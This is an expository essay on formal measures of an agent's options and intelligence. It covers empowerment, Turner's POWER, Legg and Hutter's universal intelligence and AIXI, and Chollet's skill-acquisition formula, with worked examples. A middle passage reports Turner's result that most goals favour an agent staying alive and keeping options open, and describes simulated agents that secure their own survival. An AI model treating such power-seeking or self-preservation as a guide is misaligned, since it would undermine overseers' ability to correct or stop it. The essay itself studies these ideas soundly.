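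Counting possible outcomes overstates an agent's control when chance is involved. Suppose a room has two buttons, and each turns a lamp on or off at random. Both results are possible, but it makes no difference which button a person presses, so a good measure should assign her zero control.

Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment in 2005 as an attempt to measure how many options an agent has open. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) introduce the idea by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not to. Most people would say yes, even if they have no bottle to open and haven't compared their future lives with and without one. They would also rather be rich, healthy and free than poor, sick and in prison. Salge and his co-authors think all these preferences reflect a wish to keep options open.

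It treats the world as a communication channel, like a telephone line. The agent sends its actions in at one end, and a later state (or the agent's later observation of it) comes out at the other. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that the actions could carry through:

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S_n \mid s).$$

In this formula, $s$ is the state the agent starts from, $A$ is a sequence of $n$ actions, and $S_n$ is the state after the last of them. The mutual information $I$ measures, in bits, how much knowing the actions reduces our uncertainty about the resulting state. The maximum is over all the probabilities $p(a)$ with which the agent could choose among its sequences. Knowing which of the two useless buttons she pressed doesn't reduce our uncertainty about the lamp, so her empowerment is 0 bits. If one button always turned the lamp on and the other always turned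 it off, her empowerment would be 1 bit.

In a world without chance, the formula reduces to simple counting. Mutual information is the uncertainty about the result before we know the actions, minus the uncertainty that remains once we know them:

$$I(A; S_n) = H(S_n) - H(S_n \mid A).$$

If each sequence of actions has exactly one result, nothing remains uncertain once we know the sequence, so the last term is zero. The first term is largest when every reachable state is equally likely, and then it equals the logarithm of their number. So if $R_n(s)$ is the set of states reachable in $n$ steps,

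$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \log_2 |R_n(s)|.$$

The first published example was a maze on a square grid. At each step the agent moves north, south, east or west, or stays where it is, and if it walks into a wall it doesn't move. There are $5^5 = 3{,}125$ possible sequences of five steps, but many of them end in the same place. From the middle of a large open room, the agent can reach 61 cells, so its empowerment is about 5.9 bits. From a corner of the room it can reach 21 cells (4.4 bits), and from the closed end of a narrow corridor it can reach only 6 (2.6 bits).

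The original version of empowerment also requires the agent to sense the results, so an agent that can't perceive any of its effects has an empowerment of zero, however much it changes the world. This makes sense if the agent uses empowerment to decide where to go, which is one of the uses Salge and his co-authors intend. For measuring reach, it is better to use the states themselves, since the outage affects the people in the dark district whether or not the relay can sense it.

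Empowerment doesn't measure how much is at stake. A relay that can connect or disconnect a district's power supply has 1 bit of empowerment over it, the same as a switch has over a desk lamp, because each has two possible results.

### A key and a door

The horizon can matter a great deal. Imagine a robot on an eight-by-eight floor of 64 cells. It starts in a corner of the floor, inside a walled two-by-two room whose only door is locked. The key is under a heavy panel in the robot's starting cell. To get it, the robot has to lift ten times in a row, because the panel drops back whenever the robot stops. It can then leave through the door, which opens from the room's diagonally opposite cell. At each step the robot can move in one of four directions, stay where it is, or lift. We count only which cell it ends up in.

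| Steps allowed | Cells the robot could end up in | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 bits |
| 12 | 4 | 2 bits |
| 13 | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| 18 | 37 | 5.2 bits |
| 24 | 64 | 6 bits |

The robot can reach any cell in the room within two steps. It can reach no new cells in the next ten steps, because it needs ten lifts and two moves to get to the door with the key. It can be outside on the thirteenth step and anywhere on the floor by the twenty-fourth. Someone who tested it with a horizon of ten steps would conclude that it was shut in for good, and would get the same result if there were no key.

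The robot's reach grows from 4 cells to 64 between the second step and the twenty-fourth only because it has time to do something that helps later. It doesn't become more intelligent in that time, and it doesn't have to learn anything if its makers gave it a map and told it about the key.

### What the reachable states are worth

An agent might be able to reach many states that are all equally useless. A machine that can place a needle at any of a billion points within a millimetre has about 30 bits of empowerment, but few people would have a reason to care which point the needle was at. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the possible states form a continuous range, empowerment can be as large as you like while giving the agent almost no ability to adapt to a new goal. It also proves that when the number of states is finite, higher empowerment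 guarantees at least a certain ability to adapt, provided the goals don't systematically favour some outcomes over others.

POWER measures usefulness directly. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, introduces it as a way to measure how much an agent in a given position could achieve, averaged over many goals it might have. A goal here is a reward function $R$, which assigns a number to every state. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that the goals come from,

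$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

The term $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward the agent could expect to collect from state $s$ onwards if it acted optimally. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the starting state, which the agent gets whatever it does. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over goals, and the fraction in front converts the total into a reward per step.

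The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, replaces the horizon. A reward $k$ steps away counts for $\gamma^k$ of its full value. A reward 24 steps away counts for 8% of its value when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 79% when $\gamma = 0.99$.

For the robot, suppose each cell gets a random reward between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is close to 0, only the next step matters. The robot can stay in its corner or move to one of two neighbouring cells, and the best of three random rewards is 0.75 on average. If $\gamma$ is close to 1, travel time hardly matters, so the robot can fetch the key, walk to the best of the 64 cells and stay there, for an average reward of about 0.98 per step. Without a key, the robot would be limited to four cells, and the best of four averages 0.8.

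The key doesn't look very valuable by this measure, because the best of four random cells is usually quite good already. It matters much more if exactly one cell on the floor has a reward of 1 and the rest have nothing. A patient robot without the key then has a POWER of 4/64, or about 0.06, which is the chance that the rewarded cell is inside the room. With the key, its POWER is nearly 1. The POWER of a position therefore depends on which goals are included and how likely each one is, and someone has to choose both.

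Turner considers POWER a better measure than empowerment and uses it to prove that, in a range of situations, an agent can best achieve most goals by staying alive and keeping its options open. In the robot example, if rewards are random, the best cell is outside the room 60 times out of 64, so for about 94% of its possible goals, a patient robot does best by going for the key.

### Having the option and knowing how to use it

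So far we have assumed that the robot knows about the key. Suppose it doesn't. The room, the panel and the six actions available at each step are unchanged, so its empowerment at 24 steps is still 6 bits. But if it chooses its actions at random, it has less than one chance in five million of getting out within those 24 steps.

Empowerment is the same for both robots because its formula takes a maximum. As Salge and his co-authors explain, the calculation assumes that the agent is free to choose any action and ignores how it actually behaves. Empowerment therefore measures what the agent's situation permits. So does POWER, because $V^*_R$ is the reward for acting in the best possible way, though an appendix to Turner's thesis deals with agents that fall short of this.

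The relay is a clear example. It always follows one rule, so it has no options in the ordinary sense. Its 1 bit of empowerment is the control somebody else would have after taking it over. That is the right number for a security engineer, but it would mislead anyone studying the relay itself. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, warns about a similar mistake. In one of his simulations, an outside schedule determines what happens, so the agent has 0 bits of empowerment. It appears to have 1 bit if the modeller wrongly treats the schedule as the agent's choice.

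Ji and her co-authors distinguish *potential* empowerment, the most influence an agent could have from a given state, from *effective* empowerment, the influence its actual set of skills gives it there. In their analogy, a hiker on a peak with trails leading down on every side has high potential empowerment, but has high effective empowerment only if she can follow the various trails to different places. If the robot has learned four routines, one for going to each cell of its room, its effective empowerment is 2 bits whether it has two steps or 24, while its potential empowerment rises to 6 bits with 24 steps.

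Effective empowerment is much closer to current reach, which includes the agent's skills. But it doesn't measure whether the agent could acquire the skills it lacks, which is what the acquisition definition is about. Two robots can have the same effective empowerment today, and the same potential empowerment, even if one would find the key within an hour and the other never would.

José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe argue in *On Potential Cognitive Abilities in the Machine Kingdom* (2013) that machines should be judged by what they could become, as people usually judge young animals and children. A machine's potential for an ability depends on how likely it is to develop that ability and how quickly it would do so. It also depends on the machine's surroundings, because training and education can speed up development or spoil it.

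If the robot lifts, moves and waits at random, one action per second, it will take about nine years on average to lift ten times in a row in the right cell. If it can remember what worked, it then keeps the skill and meets the acquisition definition for this one capability, since nine years is a finite time. A second robot that notices the panel is loose might need a minute. A third might read a label that says where the key is. Under Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's approach, these robots have very different potential, and the third robot's potential comes mostly from information that someone else put on the label.

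### Moving, acquiring, learning and building

An agent can increase its reach in several ways, only some of which need intelligence. The simplest is to move. Within three steps, the robot can reach 10 cells from the far corner of the floor but 25 from near the middle. But moving mostly changes how *soon* an agent can do things. With enough steps, the robot can reach every cell from either place, unless it has gone somewhere it can't come back from.

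Gaining a resource or tool, such as the key, can let an agent reach states that it could never reach by walking. Money works the same way. Tsiokos gives every action a cost and counts only the sequences that the agent can afford, so an agent with no money may have no empowerment in a place where a richer agent has plenty.

An agent can also rebuild its surroundings to suit itself. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) put agents into a simulated world of blocks, similar to Minecraft. The agents had no task. They acted to raise their own empowerment, and rearranged the blocks as they did so. Agents with different bodies produced recognisably different worlds. In another experiment, an agent facing hazards first secured its own survival and then made more of the world accessible to itself. Salge and his co-authors compare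 the altered worlds to the ruins of Machu Picchu, where an explorer can tell from the stairs and doorways what sort of creature lived there.

These agents increased what they could affect without learning anything new in the usual sense. They had access to the rules of their world, used them to predict what their actions would do, and chose accordingly. An agent like this can be very good at preserving its options without being able to acquire a skill.

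Learning can affect an agent's reach in two ways. A robot that finds out about the panel has the same options as before but can now use more of them, so its effective empowerment rises while its potential empowerment stays the same. Practice can also change what an action does. A beginner who aims at a target may hit almost anything, but with enough practice will usually hit the target. Tsiokos models this second kind of learning with a skill setting in his simulated world. As he raised it, median empowerment rose from 0.73 to 1.34 bits, although the agent had gained no new tools and hadn't moved.

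Building a successor is different because the original agent may not change at all. The prisoner could spend her sentence teaching a younger inmate who will be free in a year. Some of what he does outside would then be within her eventual reach, but only if he does what she had in mind. If he uses her lessons for his own purposes instead, she has changed the world without gaining any more control over it. Bostrom's argument about indirect reach needs the same condition. A fast mind that builds a better mind gains the better mind's abilities only if the new mind will use them for its maker's purposes. The same is true of people who use AI systems to help build later ones.

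## Legg and Hutter: performance across all computable environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define an agent's intelligence by how well it would do across all the environments that a computer could simulate. The agent's actual position doesn't affect its score, so the prisoner would get the same score in her cell as outside it, even though where she is changes how much she can affect. The relay would get a very low score, because few environments reward cutting the power at a set frequency.

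Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) starts from their informal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and defines each part mathematically. The idea is still a standard candidate for a definition of intelligence. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) includes reward optimisation among six representative definitions, but prefers one that combines predicting the future with benefiting from the predictions.

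### Turning goals into rewards

To pursue a goal, an agent needs some way of knowing what the goal is. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one, and explaining it in words wouldn't work for agents that don't understand language, such as dogs. Legg and Hutter use rewards instead, as animal trainers do.

One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game with two coins. In each round, the player guesses how many heads will come up (0, 1 or 2) and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so it is the best guess. If the coins are biased enough to favor another guess, a player who keeps count will eventually notice and switch to it.

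If this game paid a dollar for every correct guess and went on forever, any player who kept guessing correctly now and then would collect an infinite total, so the totals wouldn't separate good players from bad ones. The usual remedy is a discount factor, like the one in POWER, that shrinks each reward according to how far in the future it is. Legg and Hutter object that this sets a horizon. With a discount factor of 0.95, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess, and whatever the horizon, some task needs a longer one.

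They therefore admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The score of agent $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ is its expected total reward,

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu} = \mathbb{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1,$$

where $r_i$ is the reward in round $i$. The coin game qualifies if a correct guess pays 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third, and so on. With fair coins, a player who always guesses one head then has an expected total of 0.5. Always guessing two heads gives 0.25, and guessing at random gives about 0.33.

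Legg and Hutter assume that the environment gives the agent rewards totaling at most 1, but the universe doesn't obviously provide rewards or limit their total. They concede that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that rewards the agent based on the state of the world. They include this system in the environment to keep the mathematics simple.

### Which environments, and how much each one counts

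Legg and Hutter's "wide range" is all computable environments with limited total reward. An environment is computable if some program can calculate the probabilities of what happens next, so the coin game is included even though no program can predict the tosses. Without this restriction, some environments would have no finite description, and nobody could test an agent in them with a computer. Most would also be so irregular that there would be nothing to learn.

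There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter weight them using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for $k$ = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. The correct answer on an intelligence test is 10, which suggests that people treat a preference for simplicity as part of intelligence.

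This preference doesn't guarantee success. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn, and asks "Yes or no?" You get the note if you say yes and lose it if you say no. After a dozen rounds, any sensible person will keep saying yes, but the man shoots anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round. Someone not intelligent enough to spot the pattern might say no and live. A good measure should therefore favour people who draw the sensible conclusion on average over many environments.

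To get this effect, they give each environment the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, where $K(\mu)$ is its Kolmogorov complexity, so each extra bit of program length halves the weight. Universal intelligence is the weighted sum of the agent's scores:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here $E$ is the set of all environments that Legg and Hutter allow. The weights depend on an environment's complexity, which can be quite different from its difficulty. For example, a very complex environment is as easy as possible if it gives the agent the full reward whatever it does.

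Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very poorly on this measure because it can't exploit even trivial patterns outside chess. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed. This learner usually repeats the action that has brought the best rewards, and acts at random one time in ten.

Agents that remember more or plan further ahead rank higher still. In one of their games, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and collect a larger one on the way down. The basic learner mostly rests, while an agent that plans two rounds ahead climbs and earns over five times as much over those rounds. Legg and Hutter don't know where humans would rank. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for information from the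 sense organs, and some learning algorithms might do better overall.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter had already defined AIXI, the agent that gets the highest possible score. AIXI starts with every computable environment $\mu$ as a hypothesis about where it is, and gives each a weight of $2^{-K(\mu)}$. After each observation, it shifts weight toward the environments that made the observation likely. To choose an action, it considers every way the interaction could continue, averages the total reward over the hypotheses, and picks the action with the highest average.

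A cut-down AIXI with only two hypotheses shows how this works. Suppose it is playing the coin game, and either the coins are fair or each lands heads 90% of the time. Let the fair game have a complexity of 2 bits and the biased game 3 bits, so that the fair game has twice the weight, or a probability of 2/3. Before the first toss, guessing one head has a 39% chance of being right:

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.18 \approx 0.39.$$

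Guessing two heads has a 44% chance of being right, so the agent starts with that guess, even though it considers fair coins more likely. If one head comes up, the probability that the coins are fair rises to about 85%, and the agent switches to guessing one head.

The full AIXI can't run on any computer. It would need the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment, which no program can calculate, and even with those numbers, averaging over the environments would take far too long.

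AIXI's first place on the scale isn't independent evidence that the scale measures intelligence, because Legg and Hutter adapted the measure from an ordering of agents in the theory of AIXI, as they say in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, an earlier and shorter version of their paper. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that maximal intelligence on this scale amounts to Bayes optimality, a result that follows almost directly from the formula. An agent is Bayes optimal if it gets the most expected reward under the chosen weights.

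### A specialist and a generalist

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. A specialist gets the full reward in the first and nothing in the other two, while a generalist gets 0.6 in each.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's score | Generalist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.6 |
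| Weighted total | | | 0.25 | about 0.244 |

The specialist wins narrowly, because environment A has more weight than B and C combined. With infinitely many environments, a specialist is usually much less likely to win, since its total can't exceed the weight of the few environments it is good at. Deep Blue's total, for example, can't exceed the small weight of chess.

But complexity depends on the reference machine, the universal machine that runs the programs, just as something that takes a single command in one programming language may take twenty lines in another. On a different machine, A might need 5 bits and C only 2. Without any change in either agent, the specialist's total would then fall to 1/32, or about 0.031, while the generalist's would stay at 0.244.

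### What slow learning costs

Herbert Woodrow defined intelligence as the capacity to acquire capacity. In discussing this definition, Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. They think the answer depends on how soon the agent must be able to deal with a task. An agent that must deal with it immediately may need only experience, while an agent with a very long time may need hardly any intelligence, since trying a vast number of solutions could be enough. They conclude that intelligence is "the ability to adapt and learn as quickly as possible", given the constraints of the problem.

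This directly challenges the acquisition definition, which sets no deadline. The first section's program, which searches through all possible programs, does well under that definition, but Legg and Hutter don't think that kind of success shows much intelligence.

Slow learning lowers an agent's score in the formula because the total covers the period when the agent was still learning. In the biased coin game, two heads come up 81% of the time and one head 18%. An agent that guesses two heads from the start has an expected total of 0.81. If it guesses one head for three rounds before switching, its expected total is only 0.26, because most of the money is available in those first rounds. If it switches after ten rounds, it gets barely more than the 0.18 it would have got by never learning. All of these agents except the one that never learns end up equally skilled.

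Whether long exploration leaves an agent better off depends on when the environment gives its rewards. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round with one that spends 80 rounds exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds, the first has about 90 and the second has 36. The second takes the lead only after round 640.

Some environments don't penalise slowness. For example, an environment can give a single reward of 1 for the first correct answer, whenever it comes, and stay within the reward limit. An exhaustive search would earn the full reward there if it was certain to reach the answer eventually. But in an environment like the coin game, where the rewards keep halving, an agent that took a thousand rounds to learn anything would gain almost no reward from its learning, though it could still fully satisfy the acquisition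 definition.

Time here means rounds of interaction. An agent could think for a million years between rounds without lowering its score, so Hall's AI that runs a thousand times faster than a person would get the same score at normal speed. Legg and Hutter defend this by imagining a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human. They argue that nobody would call it *more* intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They regard computing efficiency as important but separate from intelligence.

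The formula doesn't distinguish learning from knowing in advance. In the formula, an agent is just a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action. A language model with fixed weights can therefore count as a learner, as long as the history fits in its input, and so can a look-up table with an entry for every possible history.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that a lookup table can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. The table lists what AIXI would do in the first $k$ rounds, for a large enough $k$, and then repeats one action forever. Later rewards are discounted, so what happens after round $k$ has little effect on the score. Legg and Hutter say they don't care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, provided it performs well. But the table can't acquire any new capability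 after round $k$, so it fails the acquisition definition even though its universal intelligence is nearly maximal.

Universal intelligence therefore differs from both present skill and eventual ability. An expert at only one game scores badly, a beginner that learns quickly can score well, and a very slow learner may score close to zero even if it would eventually master everything.

### Making a test out of it

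Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly. There is no general method for finding the shortest program, the sum covers infinitely many environments, and the interaction in each one goes on forever.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a test, and compare theirs to the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one with no regularities. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so statisticians check for a large number of them. If passing those checks were the definition, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all and call it random. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating universal intelligence by testing the agent in a large sample of randomly generated environments.

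Hernández-Orallo and Dowe found in *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010) that sampling wasn't enough to make the measure practical. By their estimate, about 16 very simple environments would have roughly 95% of the weight, so a genius who was bad at simple things would score badly. Many of the simple environments would also be useless for comparing agents, because they return the same thing whatever the agent does. They also thought the limit on total reward would favour hasty agents, since most environments would give their rewards early.

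They made several changes. First, they replaced Kolmogorov complexity with a version of a measure devised by Leonid Levin, which also counts the time a program takes to run:

$$Kt^{\max}(\mu, n) = \min_{p}\big\{\, |p| + \log\,(\text{longest response time in } n \text{ rounds}) \,\big\}.$$

The minimum is over programs $p$ that produce the environment, and $|p|$ is the program's length. With base-2 logarithms, a 20-bit program that takes up to 1,024 steps to respond has a complexity of 30, as does a 10-bit program that takes up to about a million. Because the number of rounds is finite, a computer can calculate this measure, though perhaps not quickly.

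Next, they limited the sample to environments in which the agent can always affect its future reward. They let rewards range from −1 to 1, required that an agent acting at random get 0 on average, and used the average reward per round instead of the total. In one example, a white ball and a black ball appear in two of three cells, and a robot presses one of three buttons, each matching a cell. It gains a point for pressing the white ball's button and loses one for pressing the black ball's. The white ball appears in the first cell half the time, and the black ball never does. A robot that always presses the first button averages +1/2, one that always presses the second or always presses the third averages −1/4, and one that presses at random averages 0.

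Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's "anytime" test adapts to the subject's level, so that the session isn't spent on problems the subject finds impossible or trivial. An examiner can stop it at any moment and get a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. They intended it for any subject, from an ape to a future machine, working at any speed. Some of their tests also take physical time into account. They argue that ignoring it would make building an intelligent system look easier than it is, because an extremely slow exhaustive search might be good enough.

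The anytime test resolves the complaint that universal intelligence is impractical, but it estimates a different quantity. It gives more weight to complex environments, allows negative rewards, and may take the agent's speed into account. Someone must still choose a reference machine.

### The choice of machine

Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could change how agents rank. Replacing one universal machine with another changes each environment's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the machines. They expected this number to be small for reasonable machines, and thought that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. But an environment's weight halves with each added bit of complexity, so a 20-bit change alters it by a factor of about a million.

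In 2015 Hutter and Jan Leike showed how much a bad choice of weights can distort agents' scores. Their proofs use the fact that a valid set of weights stays valid if one shrinks them all and gives the freed weight to a single environment, because every computable environment still has some weight. For example, one could give 99.9% of the weight to an environment where the first action leads either to "heaven", where the reward is always 1, or to "hell", where it is always 0. Every agent then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action.

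To mislead AIXI, they choose a rule that a program could follow, such as always pressing the left button. They then give most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent obeys the rule, but never gives any reward again once the agent breaks it. They call this weighting a "dogmatic prior". They prove that for any small positive number $\varepsilon$, some dogmatic prior makes AIXI obey the rule for as long as its expected reward from doing so is above $\varepsilon$.

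If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, AIXI assigns the threat a probability of 99%. That probability stays the same as long as AIXI follows the rule, because the threatening environment then looks the same as the ordinary ones. If the rule is a method of predicting a sequence of 0s and 1s that gets only every third digit right, AIXI will follow it and do worse than guessing by coin toss.

Several results follow, again for any small positive $\varepsilon$:

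- Whatever machine sets the scoring weights, there is another machine such that an AIXI built on it scores within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible score.
- For any AIXI, there is a set of weights under which it scores at most $\varepsilon$ while the best agent scores at least $1-\varepsilon$.
- Any agent that a computer could run is within $\varepsilon$ of the highest possible score under some set of weights. This includes an agent that does nothing.
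- Every agent is Pareto optimal over all computable environments. This means that no other agent does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere.

Hutter had previously proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but that result became much less significant once doing nothing was shown to be Pareto optimal too. The later proof considers the first situation in which a supposedly better rival acts differently from the original agent. Some computable environment always leads up to that situation, then rewards the original agent's choice forever and punishes the rival's.

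A bad machine does less harm when the task is only to predict a sequence, because the next symbol arrives whatever the prediction was and corrects any mistake. This limits the total number of extra mistakes. An agent that never presses the other button gets no such correction. Leike and Hutter say that deliberate exploration helps, though an exploring agent can enter a trap it can't escape.

One objection is that nobody would choose such a perverse machine. The machines in these proofs are admittedly unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate each other, but found that the ranking he wanted doesn't exist. Another proposal is to allow only machines with short translations to and from a standard one, but then someone has to choose the standard machine. A generous limit on length might also fail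 to exclude the dogmatic machine. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, it can run the ordinary machine's programs with at most 7 extra bits.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes a more basic objection, rejecting Occam's razor as a reason for the definition. However, the weights must be unequal in some way if infinitely many environments are to have a finite total weight. Unequal weighting also means that the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply to the measure, because the theorem assumes that all problems count equally. But the weights don't have to halve with each additional bit of complexity. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe mention an alternative that gives equal weight to all environments up to some level of complexity, after which the weights decline very slowly.

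It is still reasonable to rank the basic learner above Deep Blue, because that ranking holds on any machine that people would be likely to choose. But the formula can't settle a close comparison, like the one between the specialist and the generalist, until someone decides which environments matter most, and the mathematics was supposed to make that decision unnecessary.

### Breadth and level

Even if everyone agreed on a machine, a single total would still combine how many kinds of problem an agent can handle with how hard a problem it can solve. The specialist's 0.25 and the generalist's 0.244 are almost equal, although the two agents have very different abilities. This is a consequence of using a single number, which Legg and Hutter wanted so that they could compare any two agents directly.

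A metric from 2021 separates the two. It first sorts problems by difficulty, $h$, and records the proportion $\psi(h)$ that the agent solves at each difficulty. The agent's level is the area under this curve:

$$\Psi = \int \psi(h)\,dh.$$

An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder has a level of 5. Another agent could have the same level by solving some harder problems and failing some easier ones. The spread measures how far its results depart from a clean cut-off,

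$$S = \sqrt{2\int h\,\psi(h)\,dh - \Psi^2},$$

and its generality is $1/S$.

| What the agent solves | Level | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to difficulty 5 | 5 | 0 | infinite |
| Half the problems at each difficulty up to 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| One problem in ten at each difficulty up to 50 | 5 | 15 | about 0.07 |

The third agent might be a savant who can solve every problem up to a very high difficulty, but only for one kind of problem in ten. The metric detects this specialisation without anyone first dividing the problems into subjects. It needs a scale of difficulty, though, and a different scale could change the result.

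An agent can be general in this sense and still be very limited. An assistant that could do every trivial task and nothing else would have infinite generality and a level close to zero. Researchers who applied the metric to humans, other animals and AI systems found that individuals could have high generality with a low level, or the reverse. In one set of simple interactive tasks, the machines were more general than the humans.

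Those experiments measured only what the subjects could already do. The same metric could in principle measure potential, but the experimenters would have to give every subject new things to learn under controlled conditions and record the difficulty of the skills each one acquired.

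## Chollet: how efficiently a system acquires new skills

Playing chess well is some evidence of general intelligence in a person, but in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet points out that the same inference doesn't work for machines. A person has to learn chess, and someone who can learn chess can usually learn many other things. Programmers, however, can build expert knowledge into a chess engine, or let a program practise on more games than any human could play. Chollet argues that with unlimited prior knowledge or training data, developers can give a system any level of skill they want.

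When a system gets a skill from built-in knowledge or extensive training data, the skill mostly reflects the developers' intelligence. The look-up table that gets nearly the maximum universal intelligence is an extreme case, because whoever filled it in had already worked out every response. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system uses its initial knowledge and experience to gain skill at unfamiliar tasks.

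### The formula

Chollet distinguishes an *intelligent system*, which learns a task, from the *skill program* it produces to do that task without further help. For example, a training algorithm for video games is an intelligent system, and the trained network it produces for one game is a skill program. The network can be more or less skilled at the game, but Chollet's definition of intelligence applies only to the algorithm.

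Leaving out a few subscripts, his formula for a system's intelligence over a range of tasks is

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\, \frac{GD}{P + E}\right].$$

The *scope* is the set of tasks being considered, and $T$ is one of them. $\theta_T$ is the skill level that counts as good enough at that task, and the task's value, $\omega_T$, is how much we care about reaching that level. A *curriculum*, $C$, is everything that happens in one course of training, including the situations, the system's responses and the feedback. Each has a probability $p_C$. The sum includes only the curricula that bring the system to $\theta_T$, so a system that succeeds half the time gets about half the credit.

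*Generalisation difficulty*, $GD$, measures how far the task goes beyond what worked in training. In one of Chollet's examples, a program learns to label points on a line. Its training points are −0.75, labelled false, and 0.15, labelled true. "True if above zero" is one of the shortest rules that fit. The next point, −0.1, is also true, so the rule fails. A longer program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would have labelled it correctly.

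The exact definitions use Kolmogorov complexity. Let $S$ be the shortest program that is good enough at the task, and $B$ the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations. Let $A_0$ be the system before training, $A_t$ the system at step $t$, and $d_t$ the data it receives at that step. Finally, $K(S \mid x)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $S$ when it has $x$ to work from. Then

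$$GD = \frac{K(S \mid B, A_0)}{K(S)}, \qquad P = \frac{K(S) - K(S \mid A_0)}{K(S)},$$

$$E = \frac{1}{K(S)} \sum_t \big[K(S \mid A_t) - K(S \mid A_t, d_t)\big].$$

*Priors*, $P$, are the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts. *Experience*, $E$, is the sum, over all steps, of the information that is relevant to the solution and new to the system. Chollet therefore doesn't count noise, or repetition once the system has learned what it needs. If a fast learner absorbs everything in ten steps of a curriculum and a slow one needs a hundred, he counts ten steps for the fast learner and all hundred for the slow one.

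Suppose both of these learners reach the same skill, with priors of 0.1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. The fast learner's experience comes to 0.1 and the slow learner's to 0.9. (I have made these numbers up to show the arithmetic.)

 Their ratios are

$$\frac{0.5}{0.1+0.1} = 2.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.5}{0.1+0.9} = 0.5,$$

so the fast learner scores five times as high on this task.

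All three quantities are fractions of the same length, $K(S)$. Chollet notes that priors and generalisation difficulty must lie between 0 and 1, but he gives no such limit for experience, which can exceed 1. If a 1,000-bit solution requires a 100-bit fact, and the system fails to take in that fact the first twenty times it appears, those failures alone add 2,000 bits, or 2.0, to its experience. The ratio has no maximum either, so 2.5 can't be read as a fraction of a perfect score.

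Prior knowledge lowers the score in two ways, because it adds to $P$ and reduces $GD$. A system that starts with 90% of the solution has at most 10% left to generalise, so its ratio can't exceed 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. A finished chess engine starts with nearly all of the solution, so it scores close to zero at chess.

Chollet wants to penalise only some of what a system starts with. He distinguishes knowledge about the world from built-in strategies for learning, and says that the strategies *are* intelligence. But he concedes that the boundary is subjective, since a brain mechanism for navigation could be either. His formula doesn't separate the two, because $A_0$ is the whole initial system, including its learning algorithm.

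Legg and Hutter's formula treats a preference for the simplest hypothesis as part of intelligence, but Chollet's does not. He says that a system which finds only the simplest program that fits its data can succeed only at tasks with no generalisation difficulty, and those tasks add nothing to its score. This is because preparing for surprises means keeping information that has been useless so far. For example, a ten-year-old who had learned only the simplest way of getting sweets would be poorly prepared for new situations. Still, finding the simplest rule can be extremely hard, as it often is in science, so giving no credit for it seems too severe.

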